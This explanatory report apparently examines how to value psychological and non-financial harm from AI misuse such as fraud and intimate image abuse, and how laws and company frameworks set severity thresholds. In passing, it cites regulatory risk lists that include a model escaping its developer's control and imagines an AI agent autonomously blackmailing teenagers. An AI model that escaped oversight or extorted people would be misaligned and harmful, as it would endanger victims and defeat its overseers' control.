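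Officials also disagree about whether to assign a higher value to children's lives, which matters for sexual extortion and school deepfakes. In 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to value a child's statistical life at twice an adult's. It withdrew the policy in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The withdrawal notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist Kip Viscusi's objection that the approach had "no sound rationale". The commission now uses one value for all ages.

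### Different prices for the same offence

The methods give very different values for assault and rape. The table includes estimates of lost health in the UK by Dolan and colleagues (2005) and results from a US study of jury awards by McCollister and colleagues (2010), both of which Johnston and colleagues cite. The amounts are in different years' prices.

| Method | Assault | Rape | What the value covers |
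|---|---|---|---|
| Lost health, UK (Dolan and colleagues) | £5,700 | £16,800 | The victim's lost health |
| Jury awards, US (National Institute of Justice) | $7,800 | $81,400 | The victim's suffering and lost quality of life |
| Jury awards, US (McCollister and colleagues) | $13,435 | $198,212 | The victim's pain and suffering |
| Life satisfaction, Australia (Johnston and colleagues) | A$87,900 | No separate figure | Anything that makes the victim less satisfied with life, including lost money |
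| Willingness to pay, US (2004 survey results) | $70,000 | $237,000 | Whatever households had in mind when they answered |

The figures differ partly because they use different definitions of the offence. The $7,800 average includes attempted assaults in which nobody was hurt, the £5,700 is for serious wounding, and the $70,000 is for serious assaults. The Australian figure covers any physical violence, which may include sexual assault.

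The values also cover harm to different people. A jury compensates one victim, but a household that pays to reduce rape may also be paying for its own members to feel safer. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is one reason their values were 1.5 to 9 times as high as earlier estimates. Another possible reason is that respondents overestimated their risk of becoming victims. In theory, their values should have been lower, because people usually pay less to avoid a harm than they would demand as compensation for it.

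Some totals also include the cost of punishing offenders. The Institute for Women's Policy Research's *The Financial Cost of Rape* cites an estimate of $448,532 per rape, which includes the cost of imprisonment. That figure would rise if courts passed longer sentences, even if victims suffered no more than before. An assessor who compares offences should therefore use values from the same method that cover the same people. Valuing deepfakes by what households would pay and frauds by the victim's lost health would be misleading, because only the first value includes the fears of people who are not victims.

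### Why poorer victims can count for less

What people would pay to avoid a harm depends partly on how much money they have. Suppose two people would suffer equally from the same month of harassment. One earns £20,000 a year and would pay £200 to avoid it, while the other earns £80,000 and would pay £800. If an assessor uses these amounts as harm weights, the richer person's suffering counts four times as much. Scaling cybercrime losses by GDP has a similar effect between countries.

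The life-satisfaction method has the same problem, because a given windfall does less for a rich person, who therefore needs more money to make up for the same harm. People who received windfalls in the Australian survey were on average older and more likely to have a job and a degree than victims of violence. When Johnston and colleagues excluded the quarter of windfall recipients who least resembled victims, the compensation fell by about 40%, from A$87,900 to A$51,500, because they were now measuring what money does for people more like the victims.

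One remedy is to use the same value for everyone, as the UK does with its £70,000. A month of severe anxiety then counts equally whoever suffers it. The National Institute of Justice study mentions fairness as a possible reason to do this for deaths, since murder victims in the US are disproportionately from the lowest income groups. The usual objection is that a poor community might prefer to spend its money on something other than safety at that price. This is a good objection if the community pays for the protection, but it is much weaker if an AI company pays, because the potential victims do not have to give up anything else.

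The other remedy is to keep the original amounts and multiply each one by a distributional weight, which is larger for people with lower incomes:

weight = (average income ÷ person's income)^η

The exponent η (eta) measures how quickly an extra pound becomes less valuable as people get richer. If η is 0, everyone has a weight of 1. If η is 1, a pound is worth twice as much to someone with half the income. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* cites estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5, and uses 1.0 to compare present and future benefits. If the average income is £40,000, the two victims of harassment count as follows.

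| | Income of £20,000 | Income of £80,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay to avoid the harassment | £200 | £800 |
| Weighted value, η = 1.0 | £200 × 2 = £400 | £800 × 0.5 = £400 |
| Weighted value, η = 1.5 | £200 × 2.83 = £566 | £800 × 0.35 = £283 |

If η is 1.0, the two people count equally, as they would with a flat value, but if it is 1.5, the poorer person counts twice as much. The choice of η matters more when income gaps are larger. Someone with a tenth of the average income has a weight of 10 if η is 1.0 and about 32 if it is 1.5. In a global assessment, a small disagreement about η could therefore change the result more than any evidence about victims.

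Distributional weights can also adjust financial losses, which a flat value for health cannot do. If η is 1.0, a theft of £1,000 counts as £2,000 when the victim earns £20,000 and as £500 when the victim earns £80,000, because losing £1,000 is usually worse for a poorer person. But an assessor should not apply the weights to a flat value as well. The flat value already removes the effect of income, so multiplying the £70,000 by 2 for the poorer victim would count a year of her health as worth two years of an average person's.

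A practical approach combines a flat value for distress with distributional weights for stolen money. The weights require data on victims' incomes, which complaint records often lack.

### Whether some harms should have a price

Some people object to putting a price on certain harms, however good the method. Violations of sexual autonomy are probably the clearest example. Making a sexual image of someone without her consent is wrong because the decision was hers, and a price seems to treat her consent as something other people can buy. The Home Office values the physical and emotional harm of a rape at £26,340, but an offender who paid the victim that amount would not have put things right. Even Brand and Price, who estimated the costs of crime, warn that it is not "always right" to reduce its consequences to money.

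Economists reply that these values are not prices at which anyone would agree to be harmed. The National Institute of Justice study values the quality of life lost in a murder at $1.9 million, but notes that nobody would give up their life for that sum. The figure comes from what people pay for small reductions in risk. This reply works well for a safety policy that slightly lowers the risk for millions of people, but it is less convincing for values based on jury awards and life-satisfaction data, which concern harm that has already happened to a particular person.

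Pricing also allows benefits to some people to cancel out harm to others. Suppose that an image generator leads to 10,000 sexual deepfakes a year, each counted as £4,000 of harm, and gives its other users £50 million worth of entertainment. The benefits exceed the harm by £10 million. Someone who believes that people have a right not to be sexualised without consent will object that the entertainment should not count against that right at all. Raising the figure to £6,000 per deepfake would make the harm greater than the benefits, but it would not answer this objection.

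The main argument for pricing suffering is that decision-makers often treat an unpriced harm as zero. The National Institute of Justice study describes an evaluation of an early-release programme for prisoners. Comparing the savings on prison space with victims' out-of-pocket costs made the programme look worthwhile, but adding the victims' suffering reversed the result. The study also gives the example of spending $15,000 to $20,000 to keep a rapist in prison for another year, assuming this prevents one rape. The expense seems excessive if a rape costs $5,100 and well justified if it costs $87,000.

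Officials can take a harm into account without putting a price on it. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to assessing policies, tells officials to consider costs that they cannot express in money alongside those that they can. It also says that the government does not choose projects only by their ratio of benefits to costs. That ratio includes only the priced effects, so an official who relies on it alone treats the unpriced ones as zero.

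The case for pricing suffering is strongest when someone has to divide a limited budget between ways of reducing harm. A company with 50 safety staff has to decide how many should work on fraud and how many on image abuse, even if it refuses to compare the two. The objection to pricing applies most strongly to decisions about whether to allow a tool whose main use is abuse, such as an app for undressing people in photos, because banning it does not require estimating how much its users enjoy it.

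For decisions between these extremes, an assessor can calculate what HM Treasury calls a switching value, the value at which an assumption would change the decision. If a safeguard costs £2 million a year and prevents 1,000 sexual deepfakes in that time, it is worth having as long as preventing each one is worth more than £2,000.

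## Combining financial and non-financial harm in one assessment

An assessor who wants to count more than money can replace h, the single figure for harm per successful offence, with a list of harms. The usual calculation then runs once for each kind of harm (k) on the list:

additional harm of kind k = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁ₖ) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀ₖ)

The number of attempts (N) and their chance of success (P) are the same on every line of the list, so adding lines requires more evidence about victims but not about criminals or the AI model. The results may be in pounds, years of health and numbers of people. The assessor can report them side by side, convert them to one unit and add them up, or set a separate limit for each.

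### Which harms belong on the list

Safety engineers developed their methods for industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and for decades they counted only physical harm. They have begun to count other harms too. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes hazards as things that could cause physical, environmental or "increasingly some psychological harm".

Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) argue in *Risk of What* that AI safety assessments should include psychological harm but not systemic harm. Systemic harm is damage to whole communities or institutions, such as discrimination or the erosion of democratic norms. They cite social media as a precedent. After evidence linked it to depression and disordered eating, the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 defined harm as physical or psychological.

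They also think engineers can adapt existing methods, such as the bow-tie diagram, which has an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left, its consequences on the right, and safeguards in between. For image abuse, the event could be a model producing a sexual image of a real person. A filter that blocks such requests would go on the left, and a quick way to take down published images would go on the right.

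They leave out systemic harm mainly because it develops slowly and depends on politics, culture and the economy, so testing a model's outputs can't reveal it. They also worry that including it would stretch "safety" to mean preventing anything undesirable. Fearnley and Habli, in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the word has already widened to cover both milder harms and new kinds of harm.

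The practical argument is convincing for a model based on N × P × h, because nobody can say what counts as one erosion of trust or how many occur in a year. But some harms from misuse are neither psychological nor systemic. A woman who never learns of a fake nude image of herself feels no distress, yet she is an identifiable victim. *SafetyAnalyst* (2024), which proposes a way to moderate AI behaviour, also lists social harms such as rejection and a damaged reputation, which can affect one person. A more useful test is whether the assessor can identify and count the victims. Harms that fail this test, such as a general loss of trust in photographs, can go in a written statement beside the figures.

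### A hypothetical comparison of fraud and image abuse

Suppose a company can release one of two models in England and Wales. The first would lead to 10,000 extra consumer frauds a year, and the second to 10,000 extra cases of intimate image abuse. The offence counts are invented, but the harm per offence comes from Cornwell and Watkins's fraud estimates and the Home Office unit costs. The Home Office has no figure for image abuse, so the table uses its figure for sexual offences other than rape.

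| Additional harm per year | Fraud model | Image-abuse model |
|---|---|---|
| Money taken from victims | £10.1 million | About £0 |
| Health lost | 88 healthy years | 601 healthy years |
| Lost output | £3.6 million | £9.9 million |
| Health services | £2.8 million | £4.0 million |
| People shown in a sexual image without consent | 0 | Up to 10,000 |

An assessor who counted only victims' financial losses would report about £10 million of harm from the first model and almost none from the second.

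The full list would show which model is worse overall if one model were worse on every line. Here the fraud model is worse for money and the image-abuse model is worse for everything else, so readers have to weigh the lines themselves. Two readers could reach opposite conclusions without either saying how much health they think is worth a million pounds. The layout can also influence readers, because splitting lost health into fear, anxiety and depression would make the image-abuse model look worse even though it did the same harm.

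### Adding the harms up

Valuing each healthy year at £70,000, as the Home Office does, gives a total of £22.6 million for the fraud model and £56.1 million for the image-abuse model. This reverses the ranking based on financial losses.

These totals are 10,000 times the Home Office's "consequence costs" of £2,255 per fraud and £5,610 per sexual offence other than rape. They exclude spending on prevention. This is appropriate for a small change in crime because, as Haslam and colleagues explain, people are unlikely to buy fewer burglar alarms when crime falls slightly. The totals also exclude the cost of responding to offences, mainly the work of police, courts and banks. Including it would raise them to £26.1 million for fraud and £59.0 million for the sexual offences.

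Break-even analysis shows how wrong an input must be before the ranking changes. The two models tie if a case of image abuse costs £2,255, which is 40% of the stand-in, or if a healthy year is worth about £4,700. England's health service has generally used £20,000 to £30,000 for a healthy year, which is far above that break-even point, so using those values instead of £70,000 would not change the ranking. The result depends far more on how much health is lost by victims of image abuse.

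The stand-in is weak evidence on that point because it covers offences that differ from image abuse. According to Parallel Parliament's *Sexual Offences and Stalking* (2022), the category includes indecent exposure, unwanted sexual touching and assault by penetration.

Changing only the assumed duration of the distress could reverse the ranking. If depression and anxiety lasted two months, as the Home Office assumes for fraud, emotional harm would fall from £4,210 to about £1,000 per case. Adding health services and some or all of the lost output would bring the total to roughly £1,400 to £2,400, and most of that range is below the break-even point. If the distress lasted as long as it does after violent offences, the total would be about £8,000.

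The two unit costs also use different price years, 2019 to 2020 for sexual offences and 2023 to 2024 for fraud, and prices rose by about 19% in between. Raising the whole stand-in by 19% would lower the break-even point to 34%, but this probably overcorrects, since both estimates start from the same £70,000 per healthy year. Raising only the costs not based on that value would put it at 38%. Either correction slightly strengthens the case that image abuse does more harm. The fraud figure is also flawed because it averages all fraud against individuals, including the misuse of bank cards, rather than consumer fraud alone.

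Adding harms up also creates a risk of double counting. When a bank refunds a fraud victim, the loss moves to the bank but is still a single loss, so Cornwell and Watkins leave refunds out. An offender who makes a fake nude image and then uses it for blackmail commits both image abuse and extortion. An assessor who covers both should assign the case to one of them or create a category for the combination. Overlap matters less when an assessment lists harms without adding them up.

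Another objection is that a total such as £56.1 million looks far more precise than it is. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that scores can hide uncertainty, particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or to allocate resources. Haslam and colleagues say that their unit costs show relative magnitudes and are not precise estimates. An assessor can respond by reporting that image abuse does more harm unless the stand-in is more than double the true figure, which is most of what the calculation supports.

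### Scores with equal weights

Some assessors avoid putting a money value on harms by scoring each option on each kind of harm and then weighting the scores. Ziosi and colleagues list this method, multi-criteria decision analysis, among the standard tools for choosing between options, but note that its suitability for advanced AI is largely untested.

Giving every criterion equal weight is not neutral. Suppose the assessor uses only two criteria, money taken and health lost, and gives the worse model 100 points on each.

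| | Fraud model | Image-abuse model |
|---|---|---|
| Money taken | 100 | 0 |
| Health lost | 15 | 100 |
| Average score | 57 | 50 |

The fraud model now looks worse. By giving both lines a maximum of 100, the assessor has treated £10.1 million as equivalent to 601 healthy years, or about £16,800 per healthy year. Nobody chose that exchange rate, and it would change if a third model with larger financial losses were added to the comparison. Anyone who uses this method should therefore calculate the implied rate and consider whether it is acceptable.

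### Separate limits for each kind of harm

When an assessment adds different harms into one total, less of one harm can make up for more of another. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar principle in ordinary risk management, under which an organisation can accept a risk if it has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. People who regard sexual privacy as a right will reject trading violations of it against other harms. They can instead set a limit for each kind of harm and require a model to meet every limit.

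Suppose the yearly limits are £20 million taken from victims, 500 healthy years lost and 5,000 people shown in sexual images without consent. The fraud model stays within all three. The image-abuse model exceeds the limit on healthy years lost and, unless many of its cases involve the same people, the limit on people shown in sexual images, and its lack of financial harm does not offset this.

Anterola and colleagues similarly keep casualties from biological attacks separate from the dollar cost of cyberattacks. But separate limits still require value judgements, because someone has to choose each one. If losing £20 million and losing 500 healthy years are meant to be equally serious, a healthy year is valued at £40,000.

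Separate limits can also allow a model that causes victims to lose £19 million and 490 years of healthy life but rule out one that causes them to lose £21 million and does no other harm, even though the first is much worse by almost any measure. The total harm allowed also depends on the number of categories. Replacing a £20 million limit on fraud with separate £20 million limits on investment fraud and shopping fraud doubles the amount of fraud that a model can add.

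Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. They find that AI companies mostly judge risks one at a time and rarely say how they combine them. One reasonable compromise is to set limits for the most serious harms and add up the rest. For example, a company could refuse to release any model that readily produces sexual images of children, and use totals to decide how to divide its remaining safety budget between fraud and harassment.

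### Whether other weights give the same ranking

Both models add the same number of offences, so their ranking under any set of weights depends only on the weight of a single offence from each. The next table repeats the comparison with the sentence-based weights and survey results from earlier sections.

| Measure | 10,000 frauds | 10,000 cases of image abuse | Which is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
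| Victims' financial losses | £10.1 million | About £0 | Fraud |
| Home Office consequence costs | £22.6 million | £56.1 million | Image abuse |
| Cambridge weight for most fraud (10) and guideline for a mid-range image offence (84) | 100,000 points | 840,000 points | Image abuse |
| ONS weights for fraud (224) and for exposure and voyeurism (41) | 2.24 million points | 410,000 points | Fraud |
| Victims who report harm to their mental health | At most 1,900 | 3,300 | Image abuse |

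The ranking holds with sentencing guidelines but not with average sentences. The ONS weight for fraud, which probably reflects unusually serious cases, would have to fall by 82% to match the weight for voyeurism. A correction that large is plausible, since the Cambridge weight for fraud is 96% lower than the ONS weight. The ranking also depends on which similar offence is chosen, since using the Cambridge weight for voyeurism would produce a tie.

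The two figures in the last line are based on different questions. The fraud figure is the sum of the Home Office's shares for fear, depression and anxiety, so it is a maximum. The image-abuse figure comes from the ten-country survey, which asked about each victim's most significant experience, likely to be worse than the average case. The order would reverse if the image-abuse share for an average case were below 19%.

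The Australian victim surveys could support ranking either fraud or online abuse as more harmful. Sharing someone's images without consent is near the top of the harm index, but fraud looks worse than online abuse when researchers compare broad groups of offences.

The evidence moderately favours the view that a case of image abuse does more harm than an average fraud. It gives much stronger support to a weaker claim, that the harm from 10,000 cases of image abuse is not close to zero. Every measure except financial loss supports this weaker claim.

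### Carrying uncertainty through with ranges

The comparison so far has assumed that both models add 10,000 offences. That number may be the least certain part of the assessment, because there is little direct evidence of uplift.

Even a good survey could miss 10,000 extra frauds. ONS estimates that there were 1.7 million consumer, advance-fee and other frauds in England and Wales in the year to March 2025, so 10,000 more would be an increase of 0.6%. The total had risen by 88% since the year to March 2017, or by about 100,000 a year on average, and nobody could separate the effect of one AI model from that trend.

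Image abuse has no comparable yearly estimate, and police figures miss the many victims who tell nobody. Benchmark scores, which Murray and colleagues use to estimate uplift in cyberattacks, may also be a poor guide to uplift in image abuse. Many image models can already make a convincing fake nude, so the increase in abuse may depend more on how easy it is to use the model and publish the images, as it did with Grok.

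An assessor can deal with this by giving each uncertain input a low, central and high value, as in the following table for the image-abuse model. The numbers of cases are invented, and the costs per case reflect the short, medium and long durations of distress discussed above.

| | £1,900 per case | £5,610 per case | £8,000 per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 extra cases | £3.8 million | £11.2 million | £16.0 million |
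| 10,000 extra cases | £19.0 million | £56.1 million | £80.0 million |
| 20,000 extra cases | £38.0 million | £112.2 million | £160.0 million |

For simplicity, suppose the fraud model is certain to cause £22.6 million of harm. Reporting only the extremes for the image-abuse model, £3.8 million and £160 million, would exaggerate the uncertainty, because its two inputs are unlikely to both be at their lowest or both at their highest. If each input has a 50% chance of taking its central value, a 25% chance of taking its low value and a 25% chance of taking its high value, the image-abuse model has about a 63% chance of causing more harm than the fraud model. Its average harm is about £55 million.

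Those two results can support different decisions. The image-abuse model has more than a one in three chance of doing less harm, yet its average harm is more than twice as high because the bad outcomes are so much worse than the good ones. A company that wants to minimise expected harm should compare the averages. If it reports only that the ranking is "63% likely", it leaves out how much more harm the image-abuse model would do if the ranking is right.

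Murray and colleagues do the same thing with continuous ranges and many more inputs, using Monte Carlo simulation. They draw all the inputs from one expert at a time, since someone who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about others. Harm weights need the same care. An assessor should draw the value of a healthy year once per calculation and use it in both models, so that it isn't £30,000 for fraud victims and £70,000 for victims of image abuse.

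Ranges also show which evidence would help most. With 10,000 cases, the total ranges from £19 million to £80 million depending on the cost per case. At £5,610 per case, it ranges from £11 million to £112 million depending on the number of cases. On these assumptions, research on how much abuse the model would add would help more than a better harm weight. The two models tie at about 4,000 extra cases of image abuse, so the most useful finding would be whether the true number is above or below that.

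Ranges of this kind describe uncertainty about the average. Murray and colleagues warn that these ranges can understate risk when a few outcomes are extremely bad, and recommend modelling those outcomes separately.

### Many small harms and a few grave ones

Some frauds are far worse than the average. One victim in the Police Foundation's *The human cost of fraud* (2026) lost his home and business. Another, a victim of romance fraud, lost £350,000 and the man she thought she loved, and said she felt "mentally, and physically horrendous for a year after". Measured by money alone, her case equals about 350 average frauds. A total would be the same whether one person suffered all of that harm or 350 people each suffered a small part of it.

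This leads to an objection to adding up harms at all. Suppose a model helps criminals send scam messages that cause 10 million people one day of mild worry. At the disability weight of 0.012 for worry about a diagnosis, each person's loss of health is worth about £2.30. The total is £23 million, which is slightly more than the harm from the 10,000 frauds and about the value the Home Office puts on the lives lost in ten homicides. Most people would not accept that a day of mild worry, however many people it affects, is as bad as ten killings.

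*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a similar puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. Many people think that one early death is worse than 5 million moderate headaches. They also find it acceptable for 5 million people to each take a one-in-a-million risk of dying by driving to buy headache tablets, which suggests that the headaches are worse than the risk. Yet they would consider it worse than one death if a poisonous gas exposed 5 million people to the same risk, so the three judgements form a cycle.

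Beckers and colleagues argue that the circle disappears once people's attitudes to risk enter the calculation. People treat the familiar risk of driving as almost zero and exaggerate the unfamiliar risk of gas, so they do not see the two risks as equivalent. This explains the judgements, but it is a poor reason to build them into a misuse assessment. Beckers and colleagues mention that many Americans drove instead of flying after the September 2001 attacks, and that more people died as a result. An assessor who copied such reactions might overrate a new kind of deepfake and underrate ordinary fraud.

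Their other suggestion, which concerns fairness, is to add up individual harms and then add a penalty if the average harm to an identifiable group exceeds the average for everyone by more than a set amount. This could matter for image abuse. In a town of 100,000 people, half of them women, 1,000 cases at £5,610 each would average £56 per resident. If 80% of the victims were women, the average would be £90 per woman. The penalty would apply only if this £34 gap exceeded the set amount, and choosing that amount is another value judgement.

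They also suggest that the protected groups could include every small group of people, so that a policy could not place a severe burden on one person. That works less well for misuse, because criminals will seriously harm someone with nearly every model they can use. Nearly all of these models would therefore receive the penalty, and the assessor would again be comparing simple totals.

A simpler remedy is to leave harm below a minimum level out of the total. Beckers and colleagues provide a basis for this by counting harm only when someone ends up worse off than a default level, which could allow for the minor annoyances of ordinary life. The 10 million people with a day of worry would then not be counted. However, the minimum should apply to the combined harm to each person rather than to each incident. Otherwise an assessor would ignore a harasser who sent one woman 500 messages, each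 only slightly upsetting.

The minimum matters more if the assessment defines psychological harm broadly. Fearnley and colleagues include temporary frustration and sadness. This is manageable in their approach because they ask whether the risk is acceptable rather than adding up every instance. In a total, many cases of frustration could outweigh fewer cases of trauma. *SafetyAnalyst* separates passing emotions from lasting conditions such as depression. An assessor could do the same, reporting the number of people who experience passing emotions and including only lasting conditions in the total.

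Any minimum severity for counting harms will exclude some that are only slightly milder than those it includes. An assessor can check whether the minimum affects the result by calculating the total with and without the small harms. If the ranking changes, readers need to know that it depends on whether many mild harms can outweigh a few serious ones.

### Counting benefits in the same way

An AI model can also prevent harm. Anterola and colleagues calculate that if defensive use of AI removed 75% of the additional harm from the most common cyberattacks, such as phishing, their total would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion a year.

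As with financial harm, an assessment needs to count the non-financial harm a model prevents as well as the harm it causes. If the fraud model also helped people recognise scams and so prevented 10,000 average frauds, it would spare them £10.1 million in stolen money and 88 years of lost health. Counting the distress the model caused but not the distress it prevented would make it look worse than it is. Counting users' pleasure or convenience but not victims' distress would make it look better than it is.

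The benefits can be large, but offsetting the harm can also take a large benefit. To offset the 601 healthy years lost through image abuse, the second model would have to free about 20,000 people from mild anxiety for a year. That count should exclude people who would have received the same help from a friend, a doctor or another AI model, just as the harm estimate excludes offences that would have happened anyway.

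Beckers and colleagues allow for a range of ordinary outcomes that are neither harms nor benefits, and question the usual assumption that a benefit is simply the opposite of a harm. A slightly more entertaining image generator might fall within this range, leaving no benefit to its users to weigh against serious abuse. An assessor can also report harms and benefits in separate columns, so that readers who reject any offsetting can still use the harm figures.

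## Severity thresholds and release decisions

An estimate of harm affects a release only if someone has decided how much harm is too much. A harm threshold is the level at which a law or company policy requires safeguards, a report or a halt. For the most advanced models, these thresholds are mostly defined in terms of deaths, injuries and financial losses. Psychological harm has a bigger role in rules for reporting incidents. The EU now bans some image tools without measuring the harm.

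### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of these models must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A risk is catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

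The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

SB 53 does not forbid the release of a model that poses such a risk. Developers set their own capability thresholds, explain what safeguards they will apply, and review those safeguards when they decide whether to release a model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious physical injury.

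SB 53 does not define "serious injury", so it is unclear whether the term can include psychological harm. Other clauses refer to "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury", so a lawyer could argue that the unqualified phrase is broader and covers psychiatric injury.

Even that reading would not cover most image abuse, because a person who asks a chatbot to undress someone in a photo is directing the model, and sexual offences are not on the list. An AI agent that blackmailed hundreds of teenagers on its own would be a closer fit, because extortion is on the list. A court would still have to accept that more than 50 of them were seriously injured and that the whole campaign was one incident. Thousands of unrelated offences could not reach the threshold, however much harm they did in total.

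The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition of catastrophic risk, and so the same gap. A fall in a company's share price does not count as lost property. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

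### The EU code of practice

In the EU, harm to one person's mental health can be enough to require a report. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice for companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that companies that follow the code comply with the AI Act, which gives companies a good reason to sign.

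A company that signs agrees to report serious incidents that its model led to, directly or indirectly. The deadline depends on the harm.

| What the model led to | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to a person's mental or physical health, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

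The deadlines start when the company learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The company must describe the harm and the victims, and can combine similar incidents in one report. Evidence on psychological harm now comes mainly from surveys, and regulators would gain more of it if companies followed these rules closely. However, the code does not specify how bad mental harm must be to count as serious. The Adelaide victim felt sick whenever she saw her photo, and two companies could reasonably disagree about whether that qualifies.

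The code's rules for assessing a model before release are much narrower. Companies must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, and the code's examples include risks to public mental health and from sexual images made without consent.

A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Sexual deepfakes will often not qualify, because older and smaller models can make them too. A company could therefore consider image abuse, conclude that it is not a systemic risk, and assess it no further. If the company's model later caused serious mental harm to someone, the company would still have to report the incident.

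Manipulation is the listed risk closest to psychological harm. The code defines it as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. This definition might cover a chatbot that persuaded millions of voters of a lie, even if none of them were distressed, but it would not cover a fake nude image that devastated one teenager.

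### Company frameworks

AI companies also publish their own thresholds. Anterola and colleagues compared the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in July 2026 and found that all three focus on cyberattacks, biological weapons and the automation of AI research. They also cite a review of 12 companies' policies, nine of which included conditions for halting a model's release.

The following table adds Meta, whose framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

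| Company | Cyber threshold | Can psychological harm trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | The model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit important software flaws | No, because it depends on what the model can do |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | The model helps with major cyberattacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Possibly, but only as a result of a cyberattack |
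| Anthropic (February 2026) | None | No |
| Meta (February 2025) | The model could enable a catastrophic cyberattack | Not on its own |

Counting the fear that follows an attack on a hospital could, in principle, push a model over Google DeepMind's threshold, which depends on expected harm. OpenAI's threshold depends on capability, so a higher estimate of distress would not change a model's test result. It could only influence where OpenAI sets the threshold.

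OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Intimate image abuse could not reach either threshold without an enormous number of victims, and it is not one of the framework's tracked categories.

A company's framework is an incomplete guide to its priorities, as Anthropic's missing cyber threshold shows. An earlier version of the company's framework described dangerous cyber capabilities but left the threshold undecided, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. Two months later, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. A company can therefore act on a risk even if it has set no formal threshold for it, but outsiders then have no published standard for checking the decision.

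### Severity scales for incidents

A threshold is usually either met or not, whereas researchers who study past incidents often grade their severity on a scale. CSET's AI harm framework, which several of these scales build on, distinguishes tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as lost privacy or damage to democratic norms. An analyst can count injuries or dollars but has to describe levels of intangible harm in words.

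MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* grades incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. The tracker has 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten categories come from CSET, and the MIT team added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true), and the sexual exploitation and abuse of children.

These additions make a clear difference for image abuse. Without them, an analyst would have to record the Adelaide case under a category such as privacy, and its financial harm would be negligible. With a separate psychological category, the analyst can rate the same incident as negligible in financial harm and serious in psychological harm. The tracker does not combine the categories, so nobody has to decide how much distress equals a given financial loss.

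The quality of the incident reports limits the results. A language model assigns the ratings, and MIT finds that it agrees with the consensus of human experts about as often as two experts agree with each other. But the "negligible" level also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. If a journalist describes a fake image without interviewing the victim, the incident may receive the lowest rating for psychological harm.

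The tracker also rates each incident separately, so if a thousand schools each had a deepfake case of moderate severity, none of the ratings would show that the problem was widespread.

### What thresholds imply about the value of a life

A threshold that pairs a number of deaths with an amount of money seems to imply an exchange rate between them. SB 53 pairs 50 people with $1 billion, which works out to $20 million per person. A survey of AI experts implies a far lower figure.

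Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to estimate how severe the harm from 24 AI risks would be over five years. Over three rounds, the experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. The first two of these thresholds equate one death with $100,000 in financial loss.

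| Threshold | People | Money | Implied value per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's severe harm | Thousands | Hundreds of billions | Roughly $100 million |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Earlier draft of SB 53 | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Expert survey, top of "substantial" | 99 | $100 million | About $1 million |
| Expert survey, "catastrophic" | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
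| Expert survey, top of "severe" | 1 million | $10 billion | $10,000 |

For comparison, the US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at $14.2 million. SB 53 implies a fairly similar figure, while the survey's catastrophic level implies one about 140 times lower than the department's.

The closeness is probably a coincidence. An earlier draft, described in a California State Assembly analysis, set the limit at 100 people and $1 billion. Legislators later halved the number of people and left the dollar amount unchanged, which doubled the implied value of a life, though nothing suggests they had changed their minds about what a life is worth.

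The word "or" also does not mean that the two harms are equally bad. Legislators may want to hear about any incident with mass casualties and, separately, any incident with very large financial losses. SB 53 also treats a serious injury like a death, so reading the two thresholds as equivalent would value a serious injury at $20 million as well.

In the survey, each level covers a wide range of harm, and the implied value varies by a factor of 100 within the same scale. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions at each level might not be equivalent. They add that the experts may have focused on one type of harm, such as financial loss, because it was easier to measure.

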